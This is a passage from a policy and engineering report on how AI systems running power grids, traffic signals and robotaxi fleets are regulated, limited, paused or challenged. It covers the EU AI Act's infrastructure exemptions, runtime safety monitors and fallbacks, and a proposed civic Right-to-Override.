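### The protections that infrastructure lacks

Residents who think their utility cuts off their district more often than neighbouring ones would want to know, to argue their case, what software the utility uses, whether anybody examined its effects on different groups, and why the software selected their district. The Act has a provision for each of these, but all three have an exception for systems under point 2. The July amendment left those exceptions in place.

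Providers must register most Annex III systems in an EU database, and public authorities must register their use of them. The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes the database as public, except for certain security-related entries. Under *Article 49*, infrastructure systems go into national registers instead, which the article doesn't require countries to make public.

The second is the fundamental-rights impact assessment. Before using a high-risk system, public bodies and private companies that provide public services must normally identify the groups it is likely to affect, the harm it could do them, and how they will respond if that harm occurs, including how people can complain. *Article 27* exempts systems intended for use in infrastructure from this requirement. This is probably the most serious of the three gaps, because only the assessment would require an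 operator to write down who might lose out.

*Article 86* contains the third exception. It lets people ask for a clear explanation when an operator uses a high-risk system's output to make a decision that significantly harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must cover the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. A household cut off by an AI system under point 2 does not have this right. BEUC, a federation of European consumer groups that campaigned for the right, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that people can't challenge unfair or mistaken decisions without such explanations.

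Under Article 86 of the EU AI Act, a warehouse picker dismissed because of an AI score could ask the company to explain the decision, at least once the high-risk rules apply. Point 4 of Annex III covers AI that monitors workers' performance or allocates tasks according to their behaviour or personal traits, and Article 86 has no exception for that point. It does have an exception for critical infrastructure, so a family left without heating for two nights by an AI system could not ask for an explanation under the article.

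Security is a good reason for the first exception, since a public list of which AI system runs which part of the grid would help attackers. It is a weaker reason for the other two. A utility could tell residents that their feeder was fourth in the rotation because it serves no hospital, and this would reveal nothing about the utility's network defences. It could also publish hours of lost power by district without describing the software.

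A more likely explanation is that the Act treats infrastructure as a source of accidents. According to *Recital 55*, infrastructure is on the list because failures could endanger many people's lives and disrupt ordinary life. Tests and stop buttons are reasonable remedies for failure, but disputes over a signal plan or an outage list are usually about software that works.

Even without the exceptions, Article 86 would cover only decisions with a significant effect, so it might help a patient on home dialysis but not a driver who waits 71 seconds at a side street, however many mornings it happens. Infrastructure operators must still tell people when a high-risk system makes or helps to make decisions about them, because that duty has no exemption for point 2. But it is doubtful that a decision about a feeder counts as a decision about each household it supplies.

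### Why data-protection law seldom helps

The same difficulty limits the EU's data-protection law, the GDPR. Article 22 gives people the right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to a decision that software makes without meaningful human involvement and that has a legal effect on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The law also applies only where someone processes personal data.

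A signal controller counts cars without identifying their owners. Its decisions apply to a whole queue and have little effect on each driver. Cutting power to a feeder can seriously affect the people it supplies, but the utility chooses the line by its load, its exemptions and its place in the rotation, without evaluating those people. If an engineer approves the cut, the decision also isn't fully automated.

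Data protection law is more useful when software singles out a household. For example, a utility might use smart-meter data to disconnect a customer for missed payments, or a program might reject someone's request to be listed as dependent on medical equipment. Both decisions concern an identifiable person and could be serious enough to qualify for protection.

The AI Act's right to an explanation was meant partly to cover cases that data-protection law doesn't. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms in public life, points out that Article 86 matters only where the GDPR doesn't already entitle a person to an explanation. But Article 86 excludes the critical infrastructure systems listed in point 2 of Annex III, so the gap remains for them. People are least protected where software affects them as members of a group, as most infrastructure decisions do.

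### The United States

American rules are more scattered, and much of the federal material is advice. The most detailed advice is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and Australia's cyber agency published in December 2025 with partners in several other countries. Operational technology means the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps, breakers and signals.

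The guidance tells operators to use AI only where it has a clear benefit over simpler tools, keep people responsible for safety, and ensure the plant can keep running if the AI fails. It warns that staff may lose the skills they need to run the equipment by hand, and it advises against letting large language models make safety decisions. The advice is sensible and fits the research on supervision, but an operator that ignores it breaks no law. Because it focuses on keeping equipment safe and secure, it does little to help a customer who objects to being cut off first.

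The grid does have binding rules. NERC's reliability standards apply to the companies that run the high-voltage network, and a violation can cost more than $1 million a day. There still appears to be no mandatory standard specifically for AI in the control room. (The standards on data centres that NERC sent to federal regulators in November concern AI companies as customers of the grid.) Some general standards still apply whatever software a company uses:

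- Certified operators must staff the control rooms that run the network in real time.
- Companies must authorise and document changes to important control systems.
- Plans for manual load shedding must limit the overlap with circuits that serve critical loads, including gas facilities that power stations depend on.

The requirement on gas facilities, which followed the Texas blackouts of 2021, shows that NERC can regulate whose power stays on. NERC introduced it to protect the grid's fuel supply. No standard addresses whether the remaining cuts fall repeatedly on the same neighbourhoods.

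Federal agencies have separate instructions for their own systems. In April 2025 the White House budget office told them to test "high-impact" AI before using it, assess its effects, keep people able to intervene, and offer those affected a human review or appeal where appropriate. AI counts as high-impact when it is a principal basis for decisions with serious effects. The examples include safety-critical functions in infrastructure. The FAA could argue that SMART falls outside the definition because local managers make the decisions. Agencies can also waive the requirements.

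State measures range from an inventory of AI uses to a proposed veto. New York's utility regulator is auditing how utilities use AI and has ordered them to list every use in their operations. The inventory doesn't change any decision, but it is a sensible place to start because a regulator can't examine a system it doesn't know about. It would be much more useful to residents if utilities also listed which customers each system could affect and who set its objective.

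California considered the strictest rule. Senate Bill 833, which State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, would have required state agencies in charge of critical infrastructure to have a person monitor AI in real time and approve its plans and actions before they took effect, with some exceptions. The bill passed the state Senate but did not become law that year.

Requiring approval beforehand would suit an AI system that proposes tomorrow's outage schedule, but it can't work for split-second grid decisions or thousands of small changes to traffic lights. A rule would be easier to follow and give people more influence if it required approval of the system's objective and constraints, and of individual actions only when they were slow and serious.

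Montana's 2025 Right to Compute Act takes a much lighter approach. It mainly limits the government's power to restrict private use of computers. For critical infrastructure that AI controls wholly or partly, the operator must write a reasonable risk-management policy that takes account of a recognised standard, such as the one from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The operator writes this policy after deploying the system, when it has already decided to use it.

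### Canada's directive and Europe's platform workers

Two rules outside infrastructure law give affected people much more. Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, in force since 2019, applies to federal departments that use software to make or support administrative decisions. Before using a system, a department must complete a published questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which assigns the system one of four impact levels. The level depends partly on how serious, lasting and reversible the effects would be.

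Software may decide by itself at the two lower levels, but a person must make the final decision at the two higher ones. Departments must also give people notice, a meaningful explanation and a way to contest the result, and these requirements vary by level. The rules are close to the test of criticality and reversibility that Tomašev and colleagues proposed for AI agents, with the advantage that they are already in use.

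Canada's directive rarely applies to roads or power lines, however, because provinces and cities run most of the country's traffic signals and electricity, and the directive doesn't bind them. A signal plan also isn't an administrative decision about anyone's legal rights, privileges or interests in the usual sense. Canada's example does show that a government can sort systems by their effects on people and publish the results, which the EU chose not to require for infrastructure.

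The EU's Platform Work Directive covers people who find work through apps, such as couriers and ride-hailing drivers. Its rules on software protect the self-employed as well as employees. Platforms must tell workers the main parameters their automated systems use and the relative importance of each, so a courier is entitled to know roughly how the routing software weights its goals. None of the infrastructure rules described here gives residents a similar right.

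The directive also requires platforms to assess the effects of their systems at least every two years, with workers' representatives involved. The people who supervise the software must have the authority to override it, and the platform may not punish them for doing so, which meets one of the conditions for useful supervision. Only a person may suspend or close a worker's account. The worker can demand written reasons and a review, which the platform must normally answer within two weeks.

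Countries had until 2 December 2026 to put these rules into national law, and most governments were still drafting their laws in 2025. A directive generally can't be enforced directly against a private company, so a courier whose country hasn't passed the necessary law can't simply rely on the EU text in a dispute with an app company. The European Commission can take late governments to court, but that often takes years. In the meantime, some workers can use older national rights. Spain, for example, has required companies since 2021 to tell workers' representatives how algorithms affect their working conditions.

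The directive doesn't cover drivers whom a delivery firm employs directly and manages with its own software, unless the firm counts as a digital labour platform. It also doesn't cover the people who live along the route.

### Are the sector regulators enough?

An operator could argue that infrastructure doesn't need AI rules because regulators already supervise it closely. These regulators employ engineers who understand the equipment, and they can inspect sites and impose fines. Their rules also apply whether a neural network, a formula or a person makes the decision. That is an advantage over the AI Act, which wouldn't cover an unfair outage list written without AI. A second regulator could also add paperwork without preventing any accidents.

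A common view is that these regulators oversee overall reliability, not how it is distributed among customers. One common measure of reliability, the System Average Interruption Duration Index, is the total time customers spend without power divided by the number of customers. If all 10,000 of a utility's customers lose power for 2 hours in a year, the index is 2 hours. It is also 2 hours if 1,000 of them lose power for 20 hours and the rest never lose it. Utilities often report a version that leaves out the worst storm days, when rotating outages are most likely to matter.

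Traffic rules have a similar gap. The US national manual on traffic signals recommends enough green time for a pedestrian walking at 3.5 feet per second to cross, but it doesn't set a maximum wait at the kerb.

Energy regulators sometimes decide who bears a burden, as with Germany's minimum supply for car chargers and heat pumps and the Texas rules on load shedding. Bodies that know the industry wrote these rules, which are more useful to customers than anything in the AI Act's provisions on infrastructure.

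For electricity, it is probably better to give existing regulators a clearer duty to examine distribution, starting with outage hours by neighbourhood, whatever software the utility uses. The case for relying on sector regulators is much weaker for roads. A city usually writes its own traffic-signal policy, runs the signals and judges the results, so there may be no outside regulator to take on this duty.

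The main rules compare as follows:

| Rule | Systems covered | Binding? | What a supervisor must be able to do | What affected people are owed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Annex III, point 2 | AI safety components in infrastructure | Yes, from 2 December 2027; later or never for older systems | Understand, override and safely stop the system | Notice of AI decisions about them; no right to an explanation |
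| CISA and partners' guidance | AI in operational technology | No | Remain responsible for safety and keep the plant running if the AI fails | Nothing |
| NERC reliability standards | High-voltage grid, with or without AI | Yes | Hold a certificate and carry out load-shedding plans | Nothing individually |
| White House instructions | High-impact AI in federal agencies | On agencies, with waivers | Intervene in the system's decisions | Human review or appeal where appropriate |
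| New York's audit | Utilities' use of AI | Yes, as a duty to report | Not specified | Nothing directly |
| California's SB 833 | AI in infrastructure under state agencies | No; did not become law in 2025 | Approve most actions beforehand | Nothing |
| Montana's Right to Compute Act | Critical infrastructure that AI controls | Yes | Whatever the operator's policy requires | Nothing |
| Canada's directive | Federal administrative decisions | On federal departments | Make the final decision at the two higher impact levels | Notice, explanation and a way to contest the decision |
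| EU Platform Work Directive | Software that manages platform workers | Through national laws, due 2 December 2026 | Override the software without punishment | Main parameters and their importance; reasons and review for serious decisions |

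## How can a system be limited, paused or challenged?

Operators have good engineering methods for limiting an automated system and switching back to a simpler one. People outside the operating organization can sometimes find out what a system does, complain about it or sue, but they can rarely get it paused while it is still doing harm.

### Limits built in before use

A hard limit works best when the software cannot cross it. For example, a utility that wants to avoid repeatedly cutting power to the same feeder could give each feeder three tokens a month, remove one for every cut, and lock the software out of that feeder's switch when none are left.

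Basir (2026), in *AI Social Responsibility as Reachability*, proposes designing systems with diagrams called Petri nets, in which an action can happen only if the right tokens are present. Engineers define the outcomes that must never occur, then check that no sequence of permitted actions leads to one. This method suits harms that build up from many small decisions, each acceptable by itself. Basir also argues that a system left running will eventually enter every bad state it can reach. That claim is too strong for real equipment, which runs for decades rather than forever and may never enter some very unlikely states.

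Token limits have a drawback too. In a long freeze, every feeder could run out of tokens while the grid still needed cuts.

Engineers can't test a learning system against everything it will meet, so *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends adding protection that works while the system runs. The usual design is the Simplex architecture. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) divides it into three parts: a complex controller that performs well but has no safety guarantee, a simple controller that engineers trust, and a monitor that switches to the simple controller when the system is close to becoming unsafe.

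The monitor has to switch from the complex controller to the simple one while the simple one can still recover. Suppose a power line can carry 100 MW, the simple controller needs 3 minutes to bring the flow down, and the flow can rise by 4 MW a minute until then. The monitor must switch at 100 − 3 × 4 = 88 MW. If the engineers can prove only that the flow rises by less than 8 MW a minute, the monitor must switch at 76 MW, and the complex controller can't use the 12 MW in between. Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, try to reduce this kind of restriction for mobile robots by recalculating the safe region as conditions change.

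Switching between controllers can itself make the system unstable. If the monitor returns control as soon as the flow drops to 87 MW, the two controllers may alternate every few seconds. Waiting until the flow reaches 80 MW would help. Nesti and colleagues tested their version on a rotating pendulum and a small wheeled robot, and the simple controller prevented failures that the learning component would have caused. Those are laboratory machines, but *GURU* (2026) reports that engineers have applied the same pattern to flight control and spacecraft. The paper proposes using it for teams of AI agents and recommends giving the backup a different design, because identical copies of a program share its faults.

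A monitor protects only what its designers define and measure. It can detect an overloaded line, but a signal that keeps pedestrians waiting for two minutes counts as safe unless the definition of safety includes a maximum wait.

### Trials, staged handover and logs

In a shadow-mode trial, like the one Surtrac's developers ran in Pittsburgh, the software makes decisions but doesn't carry them out. This makes it easy to find software crashes, missing data and absurd choices, but it is a poor way to measure delay because the decisions don't affect traffic. If the new software would have given a side street a green light at 8:00, the queue there at 8:01 is still the one the old system left, and drivers have had no chance to change their routes in response.

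A trial with no serious mistakes is also weaker evidence than it looks. If software makes *n* independent decisions without a serious mistake, statisticians can be 95 per cent confident only that its rate of serious mistakes is below about 3/*n*. After 3,000 such decisions, the rate could still be nearly 1 in 1,000, which would average nearly ten serious mistakes a day for software that makes 10,000 decisions a day. Even that estimate applies only to conditions like those in the trial, so a trial in a mild autumn is weak evidence of how the software will perform in a freeze.

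Handing over control in stages limits the damage while the operator learns more. A city might let the software advise first, then act with approval, then act alone at five quiet junctions, and only later at fifty. The city should decide in advance what standard the software must meet at each step and what result would send it back a step. Otherwise, the city may expand the software's role out of enthusiasm or to meet a deadline. Lawmakers' questions about the FAA's early expansion of SMART were reasonable for this reason.

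For anyone to challenge a decision later, the operator's logs must be complete enough to replay it. They need to include the input data, the software's version, the weights, the constraints, any random numbers the software used and the supervisor's response. An investigator can then run the same version on the same data and check that it makes the same choice. She can also change one weight and see whether a district that lost power would have kept it.

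Wu and colleagues list control of the record as a separate power, and it matters here too. If the operator sends the regulator a copy of each log as the software creates it, the operator can't quietly edit the evidence later.

### Why switching off is not always safe

A machine that has stopped can still obstruct others, as Waymo's cars did during the San Francisco blackout of December 2025. In a later, more detailed account to California's utilities commission, Waymo (2026) reported that 829 of its cars operated in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which the car, by the commission's definition, couldn't proceed without help. More than 96 per cent of these ended with the car driving on by itself, and staff or others had to retrieve the rest. Not all the stops were at dark signals, and some were due to ordinary congestion.

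Requests for remote help rose above normal at about 5 p.m., and Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society pointed out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have to free them in a particular order. A fallback that works for one car can therefore fail for a fleet. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) warned that an earthquake, flood or fire could leave hundreds of cars frozen.

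Waymo has since added an alert for sudden surges in requests and a way to mark an area as blacked out so that its cars make fewer requests. These changes address the cause of the December backlog, but other causes remain. After gridlock involving Waymo cars on the Fourth of July, San Francisco's mayor asked the state for tighter rules during emergencies and major events, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026).

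A partial stop may be safer than a complete one. In November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles ordered Waymo off the state's freeways, citing an "imminent hazard". KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026) reports that the order followed encounters with construction zones on Highway 101. The regulator limited its order to the kind of road where it saw the danger, which is easier when a permit already specifies where the cars may drive.

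A good fallback state works without the part that failed and has a safe way back to normal operation. Staff have practised using it.

A junction needs two fallbacks because a faulty signal controller might show green to two conflicting streams of traffic. MARC's *OGL traffic signal basics* (2023), a guide from the Kansas City region's planning council, describes the first, a separate device at every junction that overrides the controller and sets the signals flashing when it detects an unsafe condition. The second is the flasher itself. The US national manual's chapter *Flashing Operation of Traffic Control Signals* requires it to keep working even if a technician removes both the controller and the monitoring device. TxDOT's *Flashing Operation*, from the Texas transport department, specifies flashing red in every direction after a malfunction, so that all drivers stop. To return to normal,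 the signals change to steady red, ideally for at least six seconds, before the main street gets a green light.

Flashing lights prevent conflicting greens but give pedestrians no walk signal. If the hardware works and only the adaptive software is at fault, a timed plan with a walk signal in every cycle is a better fallback.

If a utility pauses the software that rotates power cuts during a shortage and leaves every breaker as it is, the districts without power will stay without it. The fallback should be a fixed rotation that staff can run by hand, with a maximum time off for each group. The automatic frequency relays have to keep working throughout. Staff also need to restore power in stages, because heaters and refrigerators all start together after a long cut. A feeder that normally draws 10 MW might briefly draw 20 MW, so 40 MW of spare supply would be enough to reconnect only two such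 feeders at once, not four.

A depot can usually stop its robots, as long as its cranes hold their loads when the power goes off. But drivers already on the road should have a saved copy of their routes so they can finish them, and dispatchers can switch to a standard set of routes that deliver medicines and chilled food first. The firm should also decide beforehand who pays for drivers' waiting time.

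### An emergency brake for companies

In October 2026 Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, argued that every company using advanced AI needs the power to stop it. He likened this power to an emergency brake that an authorised person could use at any point during a task, according to *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised* (Constantin, 2026). He also compared a model to a powerful employee, who may make mistakes or come under an attacker's influence without being malicious.

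Nadella wants the controls on what a model can reach and do to sit outside the model, so that they don't depend on its compliance. He also wants tamper-proof records that people can read, audits that don't rely on the model under review, and quick disclosure when a system fails. His advice that companies can't rely on a supplier's assurances is notable because Microsoft sells them AI, but it also leaves more of the responsibility with the customer.

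Stopping a model mid-task can leave the task half done. For example, if an agent is moving a district from one feeder to another by opening the first switch and then closing the second, stopping it between the two steps leaves the district without power. The stop control has to trigger a fallback that either completes the transfer or reverses it.

Nadella's authorised person also works for the company or acts on its behalf. A resident whose street is dark can't use this control, and the company may have no reason to use it if the software is doing what the company wants.

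### Mushkani's Right-to-Override

Mushkani (2025), in *Right-to-Override for Critical Urban Control Systems*, proposes extending the power to pause beyond the operator. The proposal covers electricity, building controls and traffic signals that a city runs or contracts out. It has three levels of authority:

| Level | Who decides | Grounds | Longest duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: operator stop | The engineer on duty | Immediate risk to safety or the system's integrity | 4 hours |
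| 2: municipal pause | A designated city official | Measured unfairness, poor accessibility or poor service | 72 hours |
| 3: civic board hold | A standing board with community members | Serious, persistent or systemic harm | 30 days |

Any resident can request an override, but at the two higher levels only the official or the board can grant one. An override can switch the system only to a fallback that engineers have already tested. Each override produces a public notice, a log and a later report, and a board hold also requires a plan to fix the problem.

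The main measure of unfairness is the disparity ratio:

*D = (group's harm / group's baseline) / (everyone else's harm / everyone else's baseline)*

In a power shortage, harm is the electricity that customers needed but didn't get, and the baseline is the amount they needed. If people who depend on medical equipment need 20 MWh and lose 2, they lose 10 per cent. If everyone else needs 80 MWh and loses 4, they lose 5 per cent. D is then 2.

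Mushkani suggests these default triggers, which each city would adjust:

- D reaches 1.2.
- The predicted rate of hazards reaches 1 in 10,000 per hour, or about one in 14 months of continuous operation.
- A service that a group needs for access, such as a lift, is out of use for 30 minutes within 24 hours.
- Service quality falls to a locally agreed minimum.

The override is paired with a review method. Before the system starts, city staff and community organisations agree on roles, protected services and fallbacks. They map past data to see who might lose out, run the software in shadow mode, and hold a tabletop emergency exercise. The city then publishes its decision on whether to go ahead. While the system runs, the city publishes the fairness measures in near real time. After an incident, reviewers look for causes without blaming individuals.

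City staff and leaders of organisations for older people, disabled people and tenants in subsidised housing advised on the measures and fallbacks. They supplied no operating data and did not endorse the thresholds.

### Testing the override

Mushkani ran three simulations with invented data. In the first, a utility has to cut supply during one day, and its customers are either "protected", because of medical or accessibility needs, or general. In the second, a community centre's heating turns down at 20:00 although older people stay until 22:00. In the third, which covers a grid of 16 junctions, the override takes effect if the median pedestrian wait near sensitive sites exceeds 60 seconds or buses become too irregular.

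| Simulation | Measure | Software alone | With override |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power cuts | Protected customers' lost supply (MWh) | 49.72 | 14.22 |
| | General customers' lost supply (MWh) | 26.78 | 62.29 |
| | Disparity ratio | 5.61 | 0.69 |
| Heating | Hours of discomfort | 2 | 0 |
| | Energy used (kWh) | 6,920.5 | 6,997.5 |
| Traffic | Average vehicle delay (s) | 48.2 | 54.2 |
| | Average pedestrian wait (s) | 102.8 | 54.6 |
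| | Median pedestrian wait (s) | 90.4 | 55.9 |
| | Average error in bus spacing (min) | 1.59 | 0.87 |

The override leaves the total power cut unchanged at 76.51 MWh. The heating override increases energy use by about 1 per cent. In the traffic simulation, pedestrians wait 48 seconds less on average and vehicles wait 6 seconds more, so total waiting time falls as long as there are fewer than about eight people in vehicles for every pedestrian.

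These results look impressive partly because the software performs so badly alone. In the power simulation, Mushkani gave it an objective that disadvantaged the protected customers, so almost any fair rule would have beaten it. The heating system had the wrong closing time, and correcting the timetable would also have fixed the problem. It would be more useful to give the original software the same fairness limit as a constraint and then test whether an override still helped.

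The drop in D from 5.61 to 0.69 also shifts the heavier burden to general customers, who now lose 1 / 0.69 = 1.45 times as large a share of their electricity as protected customers do. If the city had measured the ratio the other way round, 1.45 would have exceeded the 1.2 limit and triggered an override. It may well be right to favour people who need electricity for medical equipment, but the city should then state how much it wants to favour them, for example by requiring D to stay between 0.5 and 1. Mushkani's limit sets only a maximum for D, so a fallback that cut off general customers completely and protected customers not at all would pass.

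Even the upper limit can fail when the groups use electricity at different times. Mushkani presents a proof that if the fallback keeps the ratio D below the limit at every moment, D for the whole period stays below it too, but that doesn't follow in this case. Suppose protected customers need 90 MWh in the first hour and 10 in the second, while the others need 10 and then 90. The utility cuts everyone by half in the first hour and by a tenth in the second, so D is exactly 1 in each hour. Over both hours, though, protected customers lose 46 of 100 MWh and the others lose 14, so D is about 3.3. The utility could avoid this by applying the limit to the running total.

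The simulation's average pedestrian wait of 54.6 seconds is also puzzling. The fallback keeps every red light for pedestrians to 60 seconds or less, so people who arrive at random should wait 30 seconds at most on average, and less if some arrive on green. The simulation's average may include several crossings per person, or periods when the original software was still in control, but the paper doesn't explain it.

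Mushkani acknowledges that the data are synthetic and describes the results as estimates of relative effects. The results show that the rules can run in a program, but they are not evidence of what an override would achieve in a real city.

### Who would sit on the board?

The details the proposal leaves open could matter more than the formula. It requires community members on the civic board but doesn't specify who appoints them, how many there are or how they vote. It also doesn't specify whether the board can renew a hold after 30 days.

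People with time and strong opinions tend to dominate local decisions. In a 2019 paper, Katherine Levine Einstein, Maxwell Palmer and David Glick studied who spoke about new housing at planning meetings in 97 Massachusetts cities and towns. Speakers were more likely than other voters to be older, male, long-term residents and homeowners. About 63 per cent opposed the housing, and 15 per cent supported it. A similar group on a civic board could use repeated holds to keep a bus-priority scheme from becoming established.

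Mushkani accepts that a real scheme would need protection against strategic overrides. Requiring measured harm makes them harder, since a board can't act on dislike alone, but it also moves the dispute to the earlier choice of which groups to measure and where to set the thresholds. A city could fill some board seats by lottery, pay members for their time, and require a different set of people to approve any renewal.

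A board can also act too slowly. Texans who lost power in February 2021 were without it for an average of 42 hours, so a board that took three days to meet would have been too late for most of them, though it could still have changed the feeder list before the next winter. The 72-hour municipal pause is faster, but it depends on the city controlling the system, and a state or national regulator usually oversees private utilities.

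Attackers may target the power to stop a system, for example if a stolen password could put every junction in a city into its fallback mode. The system should require a second person to confirm anything except an urgent safety stop, and the fallback must be safe even when someone triggers it maliciously.

The proposal is most convincing for traffic signals because the city owns them, unfair waits build up over weeks, and the fallback is an ordinary timed plan that engineers already understand. A pilot at a few junctions near a care home would cost little and provide evidence that the simulations can't.

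### The tools people already have

Audit rules and incident databases rarely give anyone the power to pause a system, as Mushkani points out. The same is true of most of the other ways to challenge one:

| Tool | What affected people can get from it | Can it stop the system? |
|---|---|---|
| Public register | Knowledge that the system exists | No |
| Impact assessment | A forecast of who may lose | Only if approval depends on it |
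| Independent audit | Measurements of what the system does | Only if someone with authority acts on them |
| Ombudsman | A free investigation of a complaint | Usually by recommendation only |
| Court | A binding ruling | Yes, though often after years |
| Collective bargaining | Agreed limits on the system | Yes, through a contract or a strike |

Registers depend on officials filling them in. Britain made its register of government algorithms compulsory for central departments in early 2024, but a parliamentary committee counted only 33 records in January 2025. Impact assessments have a similar problem. In 2024 a team led by Joanna Redden at Western University in Ontario listed about 300 automated tools in Canada's federal government, but the government had published only about 20 assessments. Many of those tools probably didn't need one under the rules, but outsiders can't easily tell which.

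Audits have had an effect when they named companies and could be repeated. In 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru showed that three companies' face-analysis products often misjudged the sex of darker-skinned women. When Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini later tested new versions, the error rates for these women had fallen by 18 to 30 percentage points. Two companies that the first audit hadn't covered had error rates of 23 and 31 per cent for the same group. The contrast suggests that publicity helped, though this wasn't a controlled experiment.

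Requiring companies to arrange their own audits has worked less well. Since 2023, New York City has required employers to publish bias audits of certain hiring software. Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found 18 audits. The law lets employers judge whether it covers their software, so the researchers couldn't tell how many of the others were breaking it. A utility that could decide for itself whether its outage software needed an audit could avoid one in the same way.

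Complaining to an ombudsman is cheap, and some ombudsmen can make binding decisions. A supplier must follow a decision by Britain's Energy Ombudsman if the customer accepts it. But a government can also use an ombudsman's investigation to defend a bad system. Australia's Robodebt scheme used averaged income data to claim that welfare recipients owed money. The national ombudsman examined it in 2017 and recommended improvements without settling whether the scheme was legal, and the government cited the report in its defence. A royal commission later found that officials had misled the ombudsman.

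A court case ended the argument about Robodebt's legality in November 2019, when the government conceded that one woman's debt was unlawful. The courts were effective, but by then the scheme had run for more than four years and wrongly claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people. Each debt was also a decision about one person, who could challenge it in court, whereas a resident who waits a long time at a crossing has no such decision to appeal.

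Courts have changed how a city runs its junctions when a law gave people a clear right. In 2018 the American Council of the Blind of New York sued New York City because fewer than 4 per cent of its signalled junctions had devices to let blind pedestrians know when to cross. A judge ruled in 2020 that this violated disability law. The next year he ordered the city to install the devices at more than 9,000 additional junctions within ten years and appointed a monitor to check its progress. The case succeeded because anyone could count the missing devices and a statute required equal access. A claim that the signal timing was unfair would have had no such count or statute to support it.

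Unions can act without proving that a system is illegal. In a 2023 study of call centres in Germany and Norway, Virginia Doellgast, Ines Wagner and Sean O'Brady found that worker representatives had negotiated limits on how employers used software to monitor and manage staff. The representatives relied on their bargaining power and on legal rights to information and a say in workplace technology. American dockworkers won stricter limits because they could close the ports. Electricity customers and pedestrians don't have this kind of power, because they can't withhold anything the operator needs.
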